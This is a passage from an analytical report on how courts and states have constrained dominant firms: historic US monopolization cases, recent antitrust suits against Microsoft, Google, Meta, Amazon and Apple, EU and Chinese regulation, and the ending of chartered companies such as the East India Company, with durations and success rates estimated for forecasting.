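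The two sides then agreed on terms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Supplemental Judgment* (1969) gave United Shoe 24 months to dispose of machine lines that brought in $8.5 million a year. The parties estimated that this would cut its market share to 33% or less. The deadline could be extended if a legal dispute held up a sale, so the divestiture was due in February 1971 at the earliest. Wyzanski was still working on the case in March 1975. The court's *Order* (1975) forbade the company's shareholders and staff to bring the company and the assets it had sold back under common control.

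AT&T's decree needed supervision because it restricted which businesses the separated companies could enter, and the boundaries between those businesses kept changing. According to Crandall, the companies filed 35 to 40 exemption requests a year in the decree's first eight years. By 1993, the average pending request was about four years old. Congress ended the decree in 1996.

Structural remedies are often expected to spare courts this kind of work, because dividing a firm leaves less conduct to police. That was broadly true of Standard Oil, whose successors became separate companies, but the AT&T and United Shoe orders combined divestiture with continuing rules that courts still had to enforce.

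### How the market moved during the case

The new oil fields that eroded Standard Oil's position before 1911 were mainly in Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas and California. They supplied about 7% of American crude in 1899 and nearly two-thirds by 1909. Standard could not control the pipelines there as it had in the East, and companies such as Gulf and Texaco (then the Texas Company) grew quickly. Crandall reports how its share of sales changed:

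| Product | Standard's share, 1899 | Average share, 1906–1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel oil | 85% | 31% |
| Gasoline | 85% | 66% |
| Kerosene | 85% | 75% |

He concludes that the break-up might have helped before 1900 but was unnecessary by 1911. The fuel oil figures support him, but the gasoline and kerosene figures are less convincing. Standard Oil still dominated both markets, with two-thirds of gasoline sales and three-quarters of kerosene sales, and gasoline was about to become the industry's main product.

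The aluminium market changed even more during Alcoa's case, and the government caused much of the change. By 1944, the government's wartime plants accounted for about half of the country's smelting capacity. After the war, it sold nearly all of them to two new competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser. American production grew from 146,000 tons in 1937 to more than 1.25 million tons in the early 1950s, and by 1955 Alcoa's share had fallen to about 40%. The appeals court's ruling against Alcoa probably influenced who could buy the plants, although the suit did not create the new competitors. Five months after the ruling, officials cancelled Alcoa's leases on several of the plants. They might have done this anyway, because a 1944 law already required them to sell the plants in a way that promoted competition.

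Crandall points out that in 1982 IBM no longer sold any product it had sold in 1969, and says that Baxter dropped the case after discovering how drastically the industry had changed. An order designed around the computers of 1969 would certainly have been out of date, but new products did not necessarily mean a weaker market position. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) quotes Baxter's press conference on the day of the dismissal, where he said that IBM "continues to have a very substantial market share". He thought it debatable whether IBM was a monopolist, but the reason he himself gave for ending the case was that the evidence of unlawful conduct was "very, very weak". Levy and Weizer, in *System Error*, likewise report that he called the suit "without merit".

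In 1995 the department had an interest in emphasizing IBM's remaining power, because it was opposing the company's attempt to end a decree from the earlier punched-card suit. But it was quoting remarks Baxter had made thirteen years earlier, when he had no such interest. His account suggests that the IBM case failed mainly because of problems with its evidence. Product turnover made any remedy harder to design, but did not by itself show that IBM had lost its dominance.

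United Shoe's market moved more slowly. The company's share of revenue from selling and leasing shoe machines fell from about 85% in 1953 to 62% in 1963. Wyzanski regarded this as progress, while the government thought the firm still dominated its market, so the two still disagreed after a decade about whether the conduct decree had worked. The Federal Communications Commission began letting competitors into parts of the long-distance business in 1969, five years before the government sued AT&T. When the commission later tried to keep one of them, MCI, out of ordinary long-distance calls, the courts overruled it. Some of the competition AT&T faced by 1982 therefore came from decisions outside the antitrust case.

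### How far seven famous cases can be trusted

The seven suits are under 5% of the 145 that Kovacic counted, and the reasons they are famous also affect how they ended. Four of the seven (57%) ended in divestiture, compared with 23% of the 145, so the seven can't be used to estimate how often the government succeeds.

The major cases probably overstate how long an ordinary monopolization suit takes, because some became famous partly for their length. The government's first suit against Alcoa lasted only 22 days, from its filing on 16 May 1912 to the agreed decree on 7 June. The decree banned certain contracts but left the company's American business intact. A firm can end a case quickly by accepting modest conditions like these, but it has a strong reason to fight a break-up.

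The seven look more representative of large suits that firms do fight. Crandall's filing dates and Kovacic's court citations cover six other early suits that led to structural remedies, against du Pont, Eastman Kodak, International Harvester, Corn Products and two coal railroads, the Reading and the Lehigh Valley. These suits took between four and eight calendar years from filing to the last appeal or the settlement, with a median of six. The three famous suits from the same period took 4.3, 4.5 and 8.3 years, so choosing famous cases does not seem to have skewed the durations much. The later suit against Paramount and other film companies took about fourteen years, slightly longer than the Alcoa and IBM cases. It began in 1938, and the last orders making the companies sell their cinemas came in 1952.

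Seven observations leave the median very uncertain. If they were a random sample of large contested suits, there would be an 87.5% chance that the true median lies between the second-shortest and second-longest times, 4.5 and 13 years. The real uncertainty is greater because the cases are not independent. The Supreme Court decided the Standard Oil and American Tobacco cases within weeks of each other, applying the same new reading of the law, and Baxter ended both the IBM and AT&T cases on the same day.

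The suits also seem to have become slower. The median time from suit to outcome was 4.5 years for the three filed before the First World War and about ten years for the four filed from 1937 onward. The later four are more relevant to a new case because all but Alcoa went through modern discovery. Two of them took about seven years and the other two about thirteen, so none was close to the median. If the government sued an AI developer in January 2027 and the case took as long as one of those four, the first final outcome would come in 2033, 2034 or 2040.

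## Technology companies under antitrust action since 1998

Since 1998, the US government has asked courts to break up large technology companies in four monopolization suits, one against Microsoft, two against Google and one against Meta. It proved a violation in three but has not obtained a lasting break-up in any. A judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later. The government's suits against Amazon and Apple have not yet reached trial.

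### Microsoft

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, accusing it of protecting its Windows monopoly by shutting out Netscape's web browser, which they thought could become a base for programs that ran on any operating system. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled for the government in April 2000. On 7 June he ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one selling Windows and the other selling everything else, including Office, but he suspended the order while Microsoft appealed.

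In June 2001, the D.C. Circuit upheld the main finding against Microsoft but threw out the break-up, because the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, had not held a hearing on the remedy, the appeals court had rejected part of his ruling on liability, and his conversations with reporters had made him look biased. The court sent the case to another judge. It advised that a firm can be held liable if its conduct was reasonably capable of helping it keep its monopoly, but that a judge should look for clearer evidence that the conduct actually caused the monopoly to arise or last before breaking the firm up.

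The administration of George W. Bush, which had taken office during the appeal, stopped seeking a break-up in September 2001 and settled in November. The settlement required Microsoft to disclose technical information that rival software needed and to let computer makers promote competing browsers. The new judge approved most of it in November 2002, and it stayed in force until 2011.

### Google's search engine

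The Justice Department did not bring another case on this scale until October 2020, when it and a group of states sued Google over search. Google paid Apple, Samsung, phone carriers and browser makers to make its search engine the default on their products. PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* puts the value of these agreements at more than $26 billion a year. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used these agreements to maintain illegal monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results.

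The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to leave open a later sale of the Android operating system. It also wanted him to ban payments for default placement and make Google share search data with rivals. On 2 September 2025, he refused both sales and the ban on payments. He did bar Google from making its deals exclusive, and he ordered it to give qualified rivals part of its search index and some data on how people use its search engine.

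Mehta thought the government had overreached, because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints. Following the Microsoft decision, he also found too little evidence that the agreements, rather than Google's lawful advantages, explained its dominance. Chrome also relies on Google's infrastructure and staff rather than operating as a separate business, and he feared that a sale would make it worse for users.

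Mehta's other main consideration was competition from AI. ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued, and he wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. By the remedies hearing in spring 2025, many people were asking chatbots questions that they might once have typed into Google. Mehta judged chatbot developers better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft, though he did not think chatbots had replaced search engines.

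This made him reluctant to impose drastic remedies on a market whose future he admitted he could not predict, but it also led him to extend the milder remedies to AI. He barred exclusive deals for Google's Gemini app so that the company could not repeat its search strategy in AI, and he let AI developers qualify for the data Google must share.

*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the opposite of what Mehta expected from AI has happened so far. One year is a short time to test his forecast, but the order lasts only six years, so the forecast has to come true fairly soon to justify the milder remedy.

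Mehta entered his final judgment on 5 December 2025, and both sides have appealed. Google wants the D.C. Circuit to throw out the entire liability finding, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. The government wants the court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). That reversal would make the conduct remedy stricter but would not break up Google. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

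### Google's advertising technology

The Justice Department and several states filed the second Google suit in January 2023. Website publishers use a program called an ad server to manage their advertising space, and an ad exchange auctions the space to advertisers. Google owns a leading product of each kind, DFP and AdX. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products together.

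Judging by the older record, a divestiture looked more likely here than in the search case, because much of this business came from Google's 2008 purchase of DoubleClick. But Brinkema had found that the government failed to prove the purchase itself was anticompetitive, and Google had spent years integrating DoubleClick's technology with its own systems.

The government asked for the sale of both AdX and DFP. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema issued a two-page order that refused every structural request, including one to open up the code for DFP's auction logic, as Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, reported. Montoya describes the reasons in her full opinion, which the court unsealed two weeks later:

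- A break-up would be too complex and too much work for Google, and orders to share data and connect with rivals could do the same job.
- Courts do not use divestiture to remedy illegal tying, as Google had argued.
- The government had not secured a buyer. Interested companies had testified, but they would not commit to buying AdX before examining it.
- AI might threaten the stability and growth of advertising on the open web, although it had affected this market less than search.

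The third reason sets a demanding test, since few buyers would commit to a purchase before a court had decided what was for sale.

Brinkema was also worried about delay. "Time is of the essence," she told the lawyers at closing arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Judge Signals Concerns Over DOJ-Backed Ad Exchange Sale* (2025). Digiday pointed out that a divestiture order would almost certainly be on hold until Google had finished appealing, and Brinkema doubted that anyone could predict the market even three to five years ahead. The likely delay became an argument for a conduct remedy, which can start sooner.

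The judge's order requires AdX to submit live bids to rival ad servers, and both AdX and DFP to work with Prebid, an open-source bidding system. Google's tool for advertisers may not favour either product. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years, though the government had wanted fifteen.

The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and credited its trial team with drawing new concessions from Google's executives during their testimony. The department had just lost the remedy it most wanted, so it had good reason to stress what it did get. Still, a company facing a forced sale has reason to offer greater concessions on other remedies, so requests for break-ups may produce stronger conduct remedies even when they fail.

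Google is appealing, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. In September the Department of Justice was still considering its options.

### Meta, Amazon and Apple

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had to show that the company still held a monopoly. It proposed a market limited to apps for keeping up with friends and family, in which Meta had few large rivals. Boasberg thought TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market too.

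The delay probably hurt the FTC, since the trial began more than four years after the complaint and TikTok grew enormously in that time. Changes in Meta's own products probably hurt it too. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC has asked that court, again the D.C. Circuit, to reinstate the case.

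The FTC and a group of states sued **Amazon** in September 2023. They accuse it of pressing sellers to use its warehouses and delivery service and of punishing those who offer lower prices elsewhere. A trial before a judge is due to start on 29 March 2027, according to Rhodes (2026) in *Price Fixing*. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides were still arguing in October over whether to delay it.

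Both Google cases took almost exactly two years from the first day of trial to the decision on remedies. If the FTC wins and the Amazon case moves at the same pace, the remedy will come around March 2029, five and a half years after the complaint.

The **Apple** case is further from a result. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in March 2024, accusing the company of making it hard for rival apps, watches and digital wallets to work with the iPhone. The Irish Times' *Apple in early settlement talks with US justice department over antitrust case* (2026) reported in July that Apple had made several settlement offers that year. In October the two sides were still disputing document collection, according to AppleInsider's *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026).

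### The score so far

| Case | Suit filed | Government sought | Remedy or other result | Years from suit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Split into two companies | Conduct settlement approved, Nov 2002 | 4.5 | Break-up overturned, 2001 |
| Google search | Oct 2020 | Sale of Chrome | Conduct remedy, Sept 2025 | 4.9 | Pending |
| Meta | Dec 2020 | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp | Government lost, Nov 2025 | 4.9 | Pending |
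| Google advertising | Jan 2023 | Sale of AdX and DFP | Conduct remedy, Sept 2026 | 3.6 | Google appealing |
| Amazon | Sept 2023 | Not yet settled | Trial due Mar 2027 | 3.2 so far | – |
| Apple | Mar 2024 | Not yet settled | Before trial | 2.7 so far | – |

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts no successes in the agencies' three recent attempts. That count excludes Microsoft, and including it makes no successes in four.

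The failure of all four attempts at a break-up is weaker evidence of a change in the courts than it may seem. Suppose the chance of a break-up was 10% each for Microsoft and Google search, where the firms had built the businesses themselves, and 20% each for Google advertising and Meta, where the firms had bought much of what the government wanted them to sell. The chance of all four attempts failing would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 52%.

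The four failures rule out a return to the early twentieth-century success rate. At the rate of Kovacic's prominent suits from 1906 to 1917 (eight of eleven), four failures in a row would have a probability of about 0.6%. At the rate of his 1969–1982 group (two of twelve), the probability would be 48%, so the recent cases look much like that group.

The government pressed for a break-up in all four recent cases but not in every suit in the older counts, so the recent failures are somewhat stronger evidence than the 52% suggests. But the failures are not independent, because Mehta relied on the Microsoft decision and Brinkema deferred to Mehta's ruling. The last two refusals therefore amount to less than two separate pieces of evidence.

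The median time in the table is 4.7 years, against about seven for the famous earlier cases. Most of this difference will probably disappear, because three of the four recent cases are on appeal. According to PYMNTS's *Justice Department to Appeal Ruling in Google Search Antitrust Case*, the D.C. Circuit generally rules about a year after an appeal notice, but the search appeal is already running later than that. If the court ruled in 2027, the case would have taken between six and just over seven years from the filing of the suit, even without Supreme Court review.

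### Europe

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can fine a company and order it to change its conduct without first going to court, although the company can appeal to EU judges. In September 2025, it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services, much the same conduct as in the American case. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, notes that the two authorities agreed about the conduct but not the remedy. The Commission's preliminary view was that Google could end its conflicts of interest only by selling part of its services.

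The Commission had already taken that view in June 2023, two years after opening its investigation. The view was still preliminary in September 2026, so Europe had been no faster than the United States on a break-up. For now, a forecaster should count the case as a fine and a conduct remedy.

Europe differs more in its use of legislation. The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. A company presumptively qualifies if it meets three tests:

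- It has had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
- It runs a core service, such as a search engine, app store or social network, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has met those user thresholds for three years.

To enforce the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission doesn't have to prove that a gatekeeper, a large platform designated under the Act, has a monopoly or has abused it. The Act bars gatekeepers from ranking their own products above those of rivals, for example, and requires them to let people install apps from outside their own app stores. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules, or 20% for a repeated offence, and can order a structural remedy after systematic violations.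 In April 2025, it imposed its first fines under the Act, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020, within days of the FTC's suit against Meta, and its duties took effect for the first six gatekeepers in March 2024. Those three and a quarter years were less than any of the American cases took to reach a remedy for one firm. A forecast based only on lawsuits can therefore miss the quicker route to a formal constraint. The Act's original list of core services included virtual assistants but did not name general-purpose AI models.

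### China

China's government acted within months against the country's largest platforms. On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was to begin. The listing would have been the largest in history.

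China's market regulator opened an investigation of Alibaba on 24 December 2020 over its practice of forbidding merchants to sell on rival platforms. Three and a half months later, on 10 April 2021, it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) and ordered it to end the practice. That month, officials also told Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, to become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

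The government did not break up Alibaba, and it soon relaxed the campaign. In 2022, with the economy slowing, China's leaders began promising support for platform companies. Regulators closed most of Ant's case in July 2023 with a fine of about $1 billion, and a year later they declared that Alibaba had corrected its behaviour. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

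Chinese officials could move this fast because they did not need a court's permission and Alibaba had little practical chance of resisting. The same freedom let them ease off once they wanted growth more than restraint. American judges are much slower, but their orders are harder to drop quietly, and the Microsoft decree stayed in force after the administration that negotiated it had left office.

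### Did the courts or the law fail?

Some think the American courts were properly cautious. A mistaken break-up is hard to undo, whereas a judge can tighten a conduct order later. Google estimates that its ad exchange, AdX, handles 55 million requests a second, and many websites depend on it for income. The markets also changed while the cases were under way, as chatbots arrived in one and TikTok grew in another. If the judges were right, break-ups are rare because the government rarely has a good enough case for one.

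Critics think that monopolization law no longer reaches dominant firms. In ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that Brinkema had found an illegal monopoly and then decided "to do nothing about it". That is an exaggeration, given the six-year order. ABC News also reports that the stock of Google's parent company had risen 45% since Mehta's decision, but the rise is weak evidence about the remedy because investors were also betting on Google's AI.

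Each of the judges' concerns is sensible on its own, whether about proof of causation, delay or new competition, but the critics have a better argument against them in combination. Almost every technology market changes during a five-year lawsuit, so a dominant firm can nearly always point to a newcomer that might soon limit its power. If that is enough to avoid a break-up, very few technology companies will ever face one. Montoya adds that the market Brinkema was trying not to disrupt had been stable only because a monopolist had captured it.

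Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup*, interviewed two people who blamed different parties for Google avoiding a breakup. Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, accused the judges of cowardice, though he thinks the lawsuits themselves deterred Google from further takeovers. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former enforcement lawyer now at Princeton, blamed the enforcers. He said they had concentrated on proving liability and had not recruited enough engineers to answer Google's claim that separating its systems was nearly impossible. Lynn largely agreed with this criticism.

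Kshirsagar's explanation is the most hopeful for the government, which could bring more engineers to the next case without any change in the law. It best fits the advertising case, where the difficulty of separation was central. It explains less of the search case, where Mehta also found too little evidence of causation, and none of the Meta case, which never reached a remedy.

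## How states ended or took over chartered companies

Governments ended the rule of all eight chartered companies in the comparison below and compensated the company or its shareholders in seven cases. The median time from a company's founding to the end of its rule was 57.5 years, with a range of 7 to 258 years. The governments didn't have to prove monopolization because they were taking back powers that they had granted or that the companies had gained while acting under their charters.

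### Companies that governed

A chartered company's monopoly usually covered its country's trade with one part of the world, and some charters also granted powers of government. The scholars Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman call companies with such powers "company-states". According to a London Review of Books review of their book *Outsourcing Empire*, these companies might set their own laws and taxes, mint money and raise troops.

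Chartering a company let a state compete for distant trade without paying for the ships and soldiers. It also suited a time when the journey from Europe to Asia took about five months, so ministers in London could hardly have run a war in India themselves.

The English East India Company acquired its powers gradually. Its first charter, in 1600, gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia and the right to make laws and punish offenders. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers, in 1669 the king gave it control of Bombay, and from 1677 it could mint money (Srivastava 2022, *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*).

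The East India Company made its largest gains through conquest. In 1757 it defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to tax the province's ten million people, about twice the population of England.

In the late nineteenth century, Britain and Germany revived the chartered company as a cheap way to colonize parts of Africa and the Pacific. According to *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* (2022), the company paid for running the colony and took the risk, and in return could profit from its agreements with local rulers, for example over land and minerals.

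### The East India Company from 1773 to 1874

English governments interfered with the East India Company almost from the start. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart 2017) recounts that James I licensed a rival trader in 1604. In the late 1690s, King William III and Parliament gave the monopoly to a rival syndicate that had offered a loan of £2 million, four times the company's offer. The two companies later merged. These rulers mostly wanted money or favours for their allies. In 1773, Parliament began trying to control how the company governed India.

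The East India Company ran out of cash in 1772, after costly wars and a famine that killed perhaps a fifth of the people of Bengal. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which put a governor-general in charge of the company's government in Bengal. The directors had said they would rather refuse the money than accept the terms. The company kept its territory, army and monopoly, and had repaid the loan by 1777.

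The next step followed a dispute over the first governor-general, Warren Hastings. In 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove him for unlawfully imprisoning an Indian ruler. They agreed, then changed their minds when his war against the Marathas, a rival Indian power, began to go better. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed a bill to hand the company's government to a council chosen by ministers. The king and the company's supporters defeated it in the House of Lords, which helped bring down the British government.

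William Pitt's milder India Act of 1784 appointed six commissioners to oversee the company's rule and forbade further schemes of conquest. The company kept its trade, its army and the daily work of governing.

The formal ban on conquest had little effect. The company went to war with Mysore in 1789 and again in 1798, and by 1803 its army had about 200,000 men, twice as many as Britain's. Distance was part of the problem, since an exchange of letters between London and India took ten months. The directors also let Hastings decide which offices to cut under the act.

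Parliament tried to punish Hastings personally as well. The politician and philosopher Edmund Burke, once a supporter of the company, led the impeachment. The trial opened in February 1788 and lasted seven years before the Lords acquitted Hastings. It still publicized the company's abuses, and Srivastava credits it with preparing the way for stricter control.

The East India Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, when its charter was due for renewal. Manufacturers and merchants, led by those of Manchester and Liverpool, had sent Parliament 130 petitions, and ministers had come to favour free trade. The company was also unlucky that an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812 and that an election followed that autumn. According to Bogart, 57% of the MPs who represented the company's interests sided with Perceval's government in April 1812, but only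 28% sided with the new government by June 1813.

Parliament let the company keep its monopoly on trade with China, probably because of the tax revenue. In 1810 duties on the company's tea, which came from China, supplied 4.5% of government revenue, compared with 0.2% from duties on the rest of its trade. The company lost the China monopoly in 1833, as support for free trade grew, and stopped trading altogether, but Parliament let it govern India for another twenty years.

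The uprising of 1857, in which hundreds of thousands of people died, led Parliament to transfer the East India Company's territories and army to the Crown in 1858. The company survived as little more than a legal entity whose shareholders still received a dividend. In 1873 Parliament arranged to buy out the dividend, and the company was dissolved in 1874.

Ending the company's rule took 85 years on the action clock, from 1773 to 1858, or 101 years on the dominance clock if it starts with the victory in Bengal.

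### How the company came to claim power as a right

During the eighteenth century, the company increasingly denied that it owed its power to Parliament. Srivastava studied how the company's directors and shareholders described its authority in the records of all 16,740 of their meetings between 1678 and 1795. The word "sovereignty" was not yet well established, so Srivastava also tracked what they said about the company's "rights".

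In the seventeenth century, the East India Company generally treated its authority as a privilege delegated by the Crown. After the conquest of Bengal, it began to treat that authority as its own. When it petitioned Parliament against a rival in 1698, it defended its "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In the dispute over the Regulating Act, it spoke only of rights. Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament in 1769 that the company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain combined, without mentioning any grant from the Crown.

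Srivastava attributes the change to the peace talks that followed wars. When bargaining with French, Dutch and Indian negotiators, the company had to state what it controlled and by what authority. The directors discussed sovereign rights more often around the time of several of these peace agreements.

After an inquiry in 1767, Parliament accepted £400,000 a year from the company and at first left open who owned Bengal. In 1773 it resolved that the company's territory and its "military and civil powers" belonged by right to the state, but the prime minister, Lord North, chose not to press the point. The 1784 act was meant to leave ultimate authority with the government. At Hastings's trial, Burke went further and argued that Parliament had never given anyone absolute power over India.

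The evidence that the language changed is strong, but the reason it changed is less certain. By Srivastava's count for 1750 to 1775, the directors discussed sovereign rights most often in 1773, when Parliament was threatening to take some of them away. That threat gave the directors good reason to call their powers rights, whatever they believed. Financial motives also explain Parliament's timing at least as well as alarm about sovereignty does. Parliament asked who owned Bengal when the province looked lucrative, and it imposed oversight when the company needed a loan.

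### What charter renewals achieved

The company's monopoly came with a guaranteed term. Once the term ended, the government could cancel the monopoly without showing that the company had done anything wrong. In the early eighteenth century, it had to give three years' notice and repay what it owed the company, so the company's loans to the state also made its privileges harder to cancel. The main renewals went as follows:

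| Year | What the state obtained | Guaranteed term |
|---|---|---|
| 1709 | Interest-free loan of £1.2 million | At least 18 years |
| 1730 | £200,000 and lower interest on its debt to the company | To at least 1769 |
| 1744 | Loan of £1 million at 3% | To at least 1780 |
| 1781 | £400,000 and a share of profits when dividends were high | To at least 1791 |
| 1793 | Cargo space for British exporters and a promise to repay debts | To at least 1813 |
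| 1813 | End of the monopoly on trade with India | China trade to 1833 |
| 1833 | End of the monopoly on trade with China | Rule of India to 1854 |

For most of the eighteenth century, governments used charter renewals to raise money, but did not always get what they asked for. Before the East India Company's 1781 renewal, Lord North demanded a loan of £2 million, lowered the demand to £1.4 million and threatened to end the charter. He settled for a payment of £400,000, which the company never made in full. Britain needed the company's army to defend India against France, and the opposition in Parliament had sided with the company.

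The renewals of 1813 and 1833 reduced only the East India Company's power over trade. Its powers of government changed at other times. The acts of 1773 and 1784 both came partway through a guaranteed term, and the Crown took over in 1858, five years after Parliament had extended the company's rule without setting an end date. Expiry dates therefore helped merchants who wanted to enter the company's markets more than they helped critics of its rule.

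### Eight companies compared

In this table, a constraint is serious if it removed a major part of a company's authority or income, or placed that part under supervision. The years run from each company's founding to the end of its governing powers.

| Company | Founded | First serious constraint | End of governing powers | Years | Main cause | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | 1600 | 1773, parliamentary oversight | 1858 | 258 | Revolt | Dividend, later bought out |
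| Dutch East India Company | 1602 | 1795, nationalization | 1795 | 193 | Bankruptcy | None, but the state took on its debts |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 1670 | 1859, loss of a trading licence | 1869 | 199 | Purchase | £300,000 and land |
| Royal African Company | 1672 | 1698, loss of monopoly | 1752 | 80 | Debt | Payment from Parliament |
| New Guinea Company (German) | 1885 | 1899, state takeover | 1899 | 14 | Losses | 4 million marks |
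| Royal Niger Company | 1886 | 1899, loss of charter | 1900 | 14 | Revolt, then purchase | £865,000 |
| Imperial British East Africa Company | 1888 | 1895, state takeover | 1895 | 7 | Losses | £250,000 |
| British South Africa Company | 1889 | 1918, loss of land claim | 1924 | 35 | Purchase, near expiry | £3.75 million and mineral rights |

Only two of the eight companies, the Hudson's Bay and the Royal Niger, were clearly profitable when they first faced a serious constraint. The East India Company would be a third if we counted the measures of 1813 and 1833, since it had recovered from the crisis of 1772. In four cases the company was bankrupt or losing money, and the government first acted by taking it over or rescuing it on conditions.

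By the 1860s, the **Hudson's Bay Company** traded furs across about a twelfth of the world's land. It had discouraged settlement, so only about 13,000 white settlers lived there. Politicians in London and Canada feared that the United States would expand into the territory after its civil war, and in 1869 the company sold its rights to the new Dominion of Canada.

The **Royal Niger Company** governed part of what is now Nigeria for fourteen years (Riaz, 2019). Africa Is Country's *Who sold Nigeria to the British for £865k in 1899?* (2014) attributes the loss of its charter to its conflict with the people of Brass, in the Niger Delta, which turned British opinion against it. But the Brass attack came in 1895, four years before the government revoked the charter, so other causes, such as rivalry with France, probably mattered too.

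The **British South Africa Company** eventually wanted to stop governing. It ruled Southern and Northern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe and Zambia, and had paid no dividend by 1910. Its directors valued the charter because they believed it gave the company ownership of all unsold land there. In 1914 the British government renewed the charter for ten years, with the support of most of the settlers' elected representatives. In 1918 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies, ruled that the company only administered the unsold land in Southern Rhodesia for the Crown.

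The ruling did entitle the company to compensation for its past losses in running the colony. It claimed nearly £8 million, and a commission awarded £4.4 million. The company would receive the money only after its rule ended, and without interest, so every further year in power was costly. It therefore agreed to leave in return for £3.75 million in cash and recognition of its mineral rights in Northern Rhodesia.

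The median of 57.5 years is not typical of any of these companies because it falls between two groups. The four founded between 1600 and 1672 lasted 80 to 258 years, and the four founded in the 1880s lasted 7 to 35. For four of the eight, losing their governing powers was the first serious constraint. The other four lost those powers about 6, 10, 54 and 85 years after their first serious constraint.

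The median also depends on which companies are included. The table covers well-documented companies that held governing powers and were not under direct royal control. It therefore excludes the French East India Company, which the crown directed from its founding in 1664 and nationalized in 1769. Adding it would raise the median from 57.5 years to 80.

The table also over-represents companies that succeeded for a while. Bogart cites a count of 28 chartered companies in foreign trade between 1555 and 1640 alone, and the London Review of Books describes many company-states as "puny and ephemeral". The Company of Scotland, for example, failed to establish itself in Panama, where Spanish soldiers killed some of its members. Including more such failures would shorten the typical lifespan and lower the share of companies that a state deliberately brought under control.

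The success rate of eight out of eight is also weak evidence, because no company-state of this kind survives and almost any list of them would show a rate of 100%. A forecaster needs to know how likely an ending was in a given period. The eight companies existed for a combined 800 years before losing their powers, which is one ending per hundred company-years, or about a 10% chance per decade. The chance per decade was about 5% for the older four and about 44% for the newer four.

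These figures wrongly assume that the risk was constant over a company's life and that the cases were independent. Phillips and Sharman argue that states grew stronger and came to believe that only states should wage war, which worked against all the companies at once.

### Two modern comparisons

In August 2026 the historian William Dalrymple published an essay in the *New York Times*, reprinted by DT Next, comparing the East India Company with today's technology companies. He argues that these companies are acquiring the powers of states through political spending, military work and control of systems that others depend on. He cites Elon Musk's refusal in 2022 to enable the Starlink satellite network near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly thwarted a Ukrainian drone operation. Dalrymple concludes that governments can still control such companies but lack the courage to do so.

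The headline of Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* (2026) is more optimistic than the history warrants. Dalrymple himself says that Parliament took 85 years and three interventions to regain control. The 85 years match the action clock, but three interventions is too few, because Parliament passed major acts in 1773, 1784, 1813 and 1833 before it took over in 1858. The conquests continued despite a ban on them, which suggests that Parliament lacked more than political nerve.

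Some of his measures of power are also weak. He compares Nvidia's market value of more than $5 trillion with Germany's annual output, but market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years. He gives a more informative figure for the East India Company, whose yearly spending in Britain equalled about a quarter of the government's.

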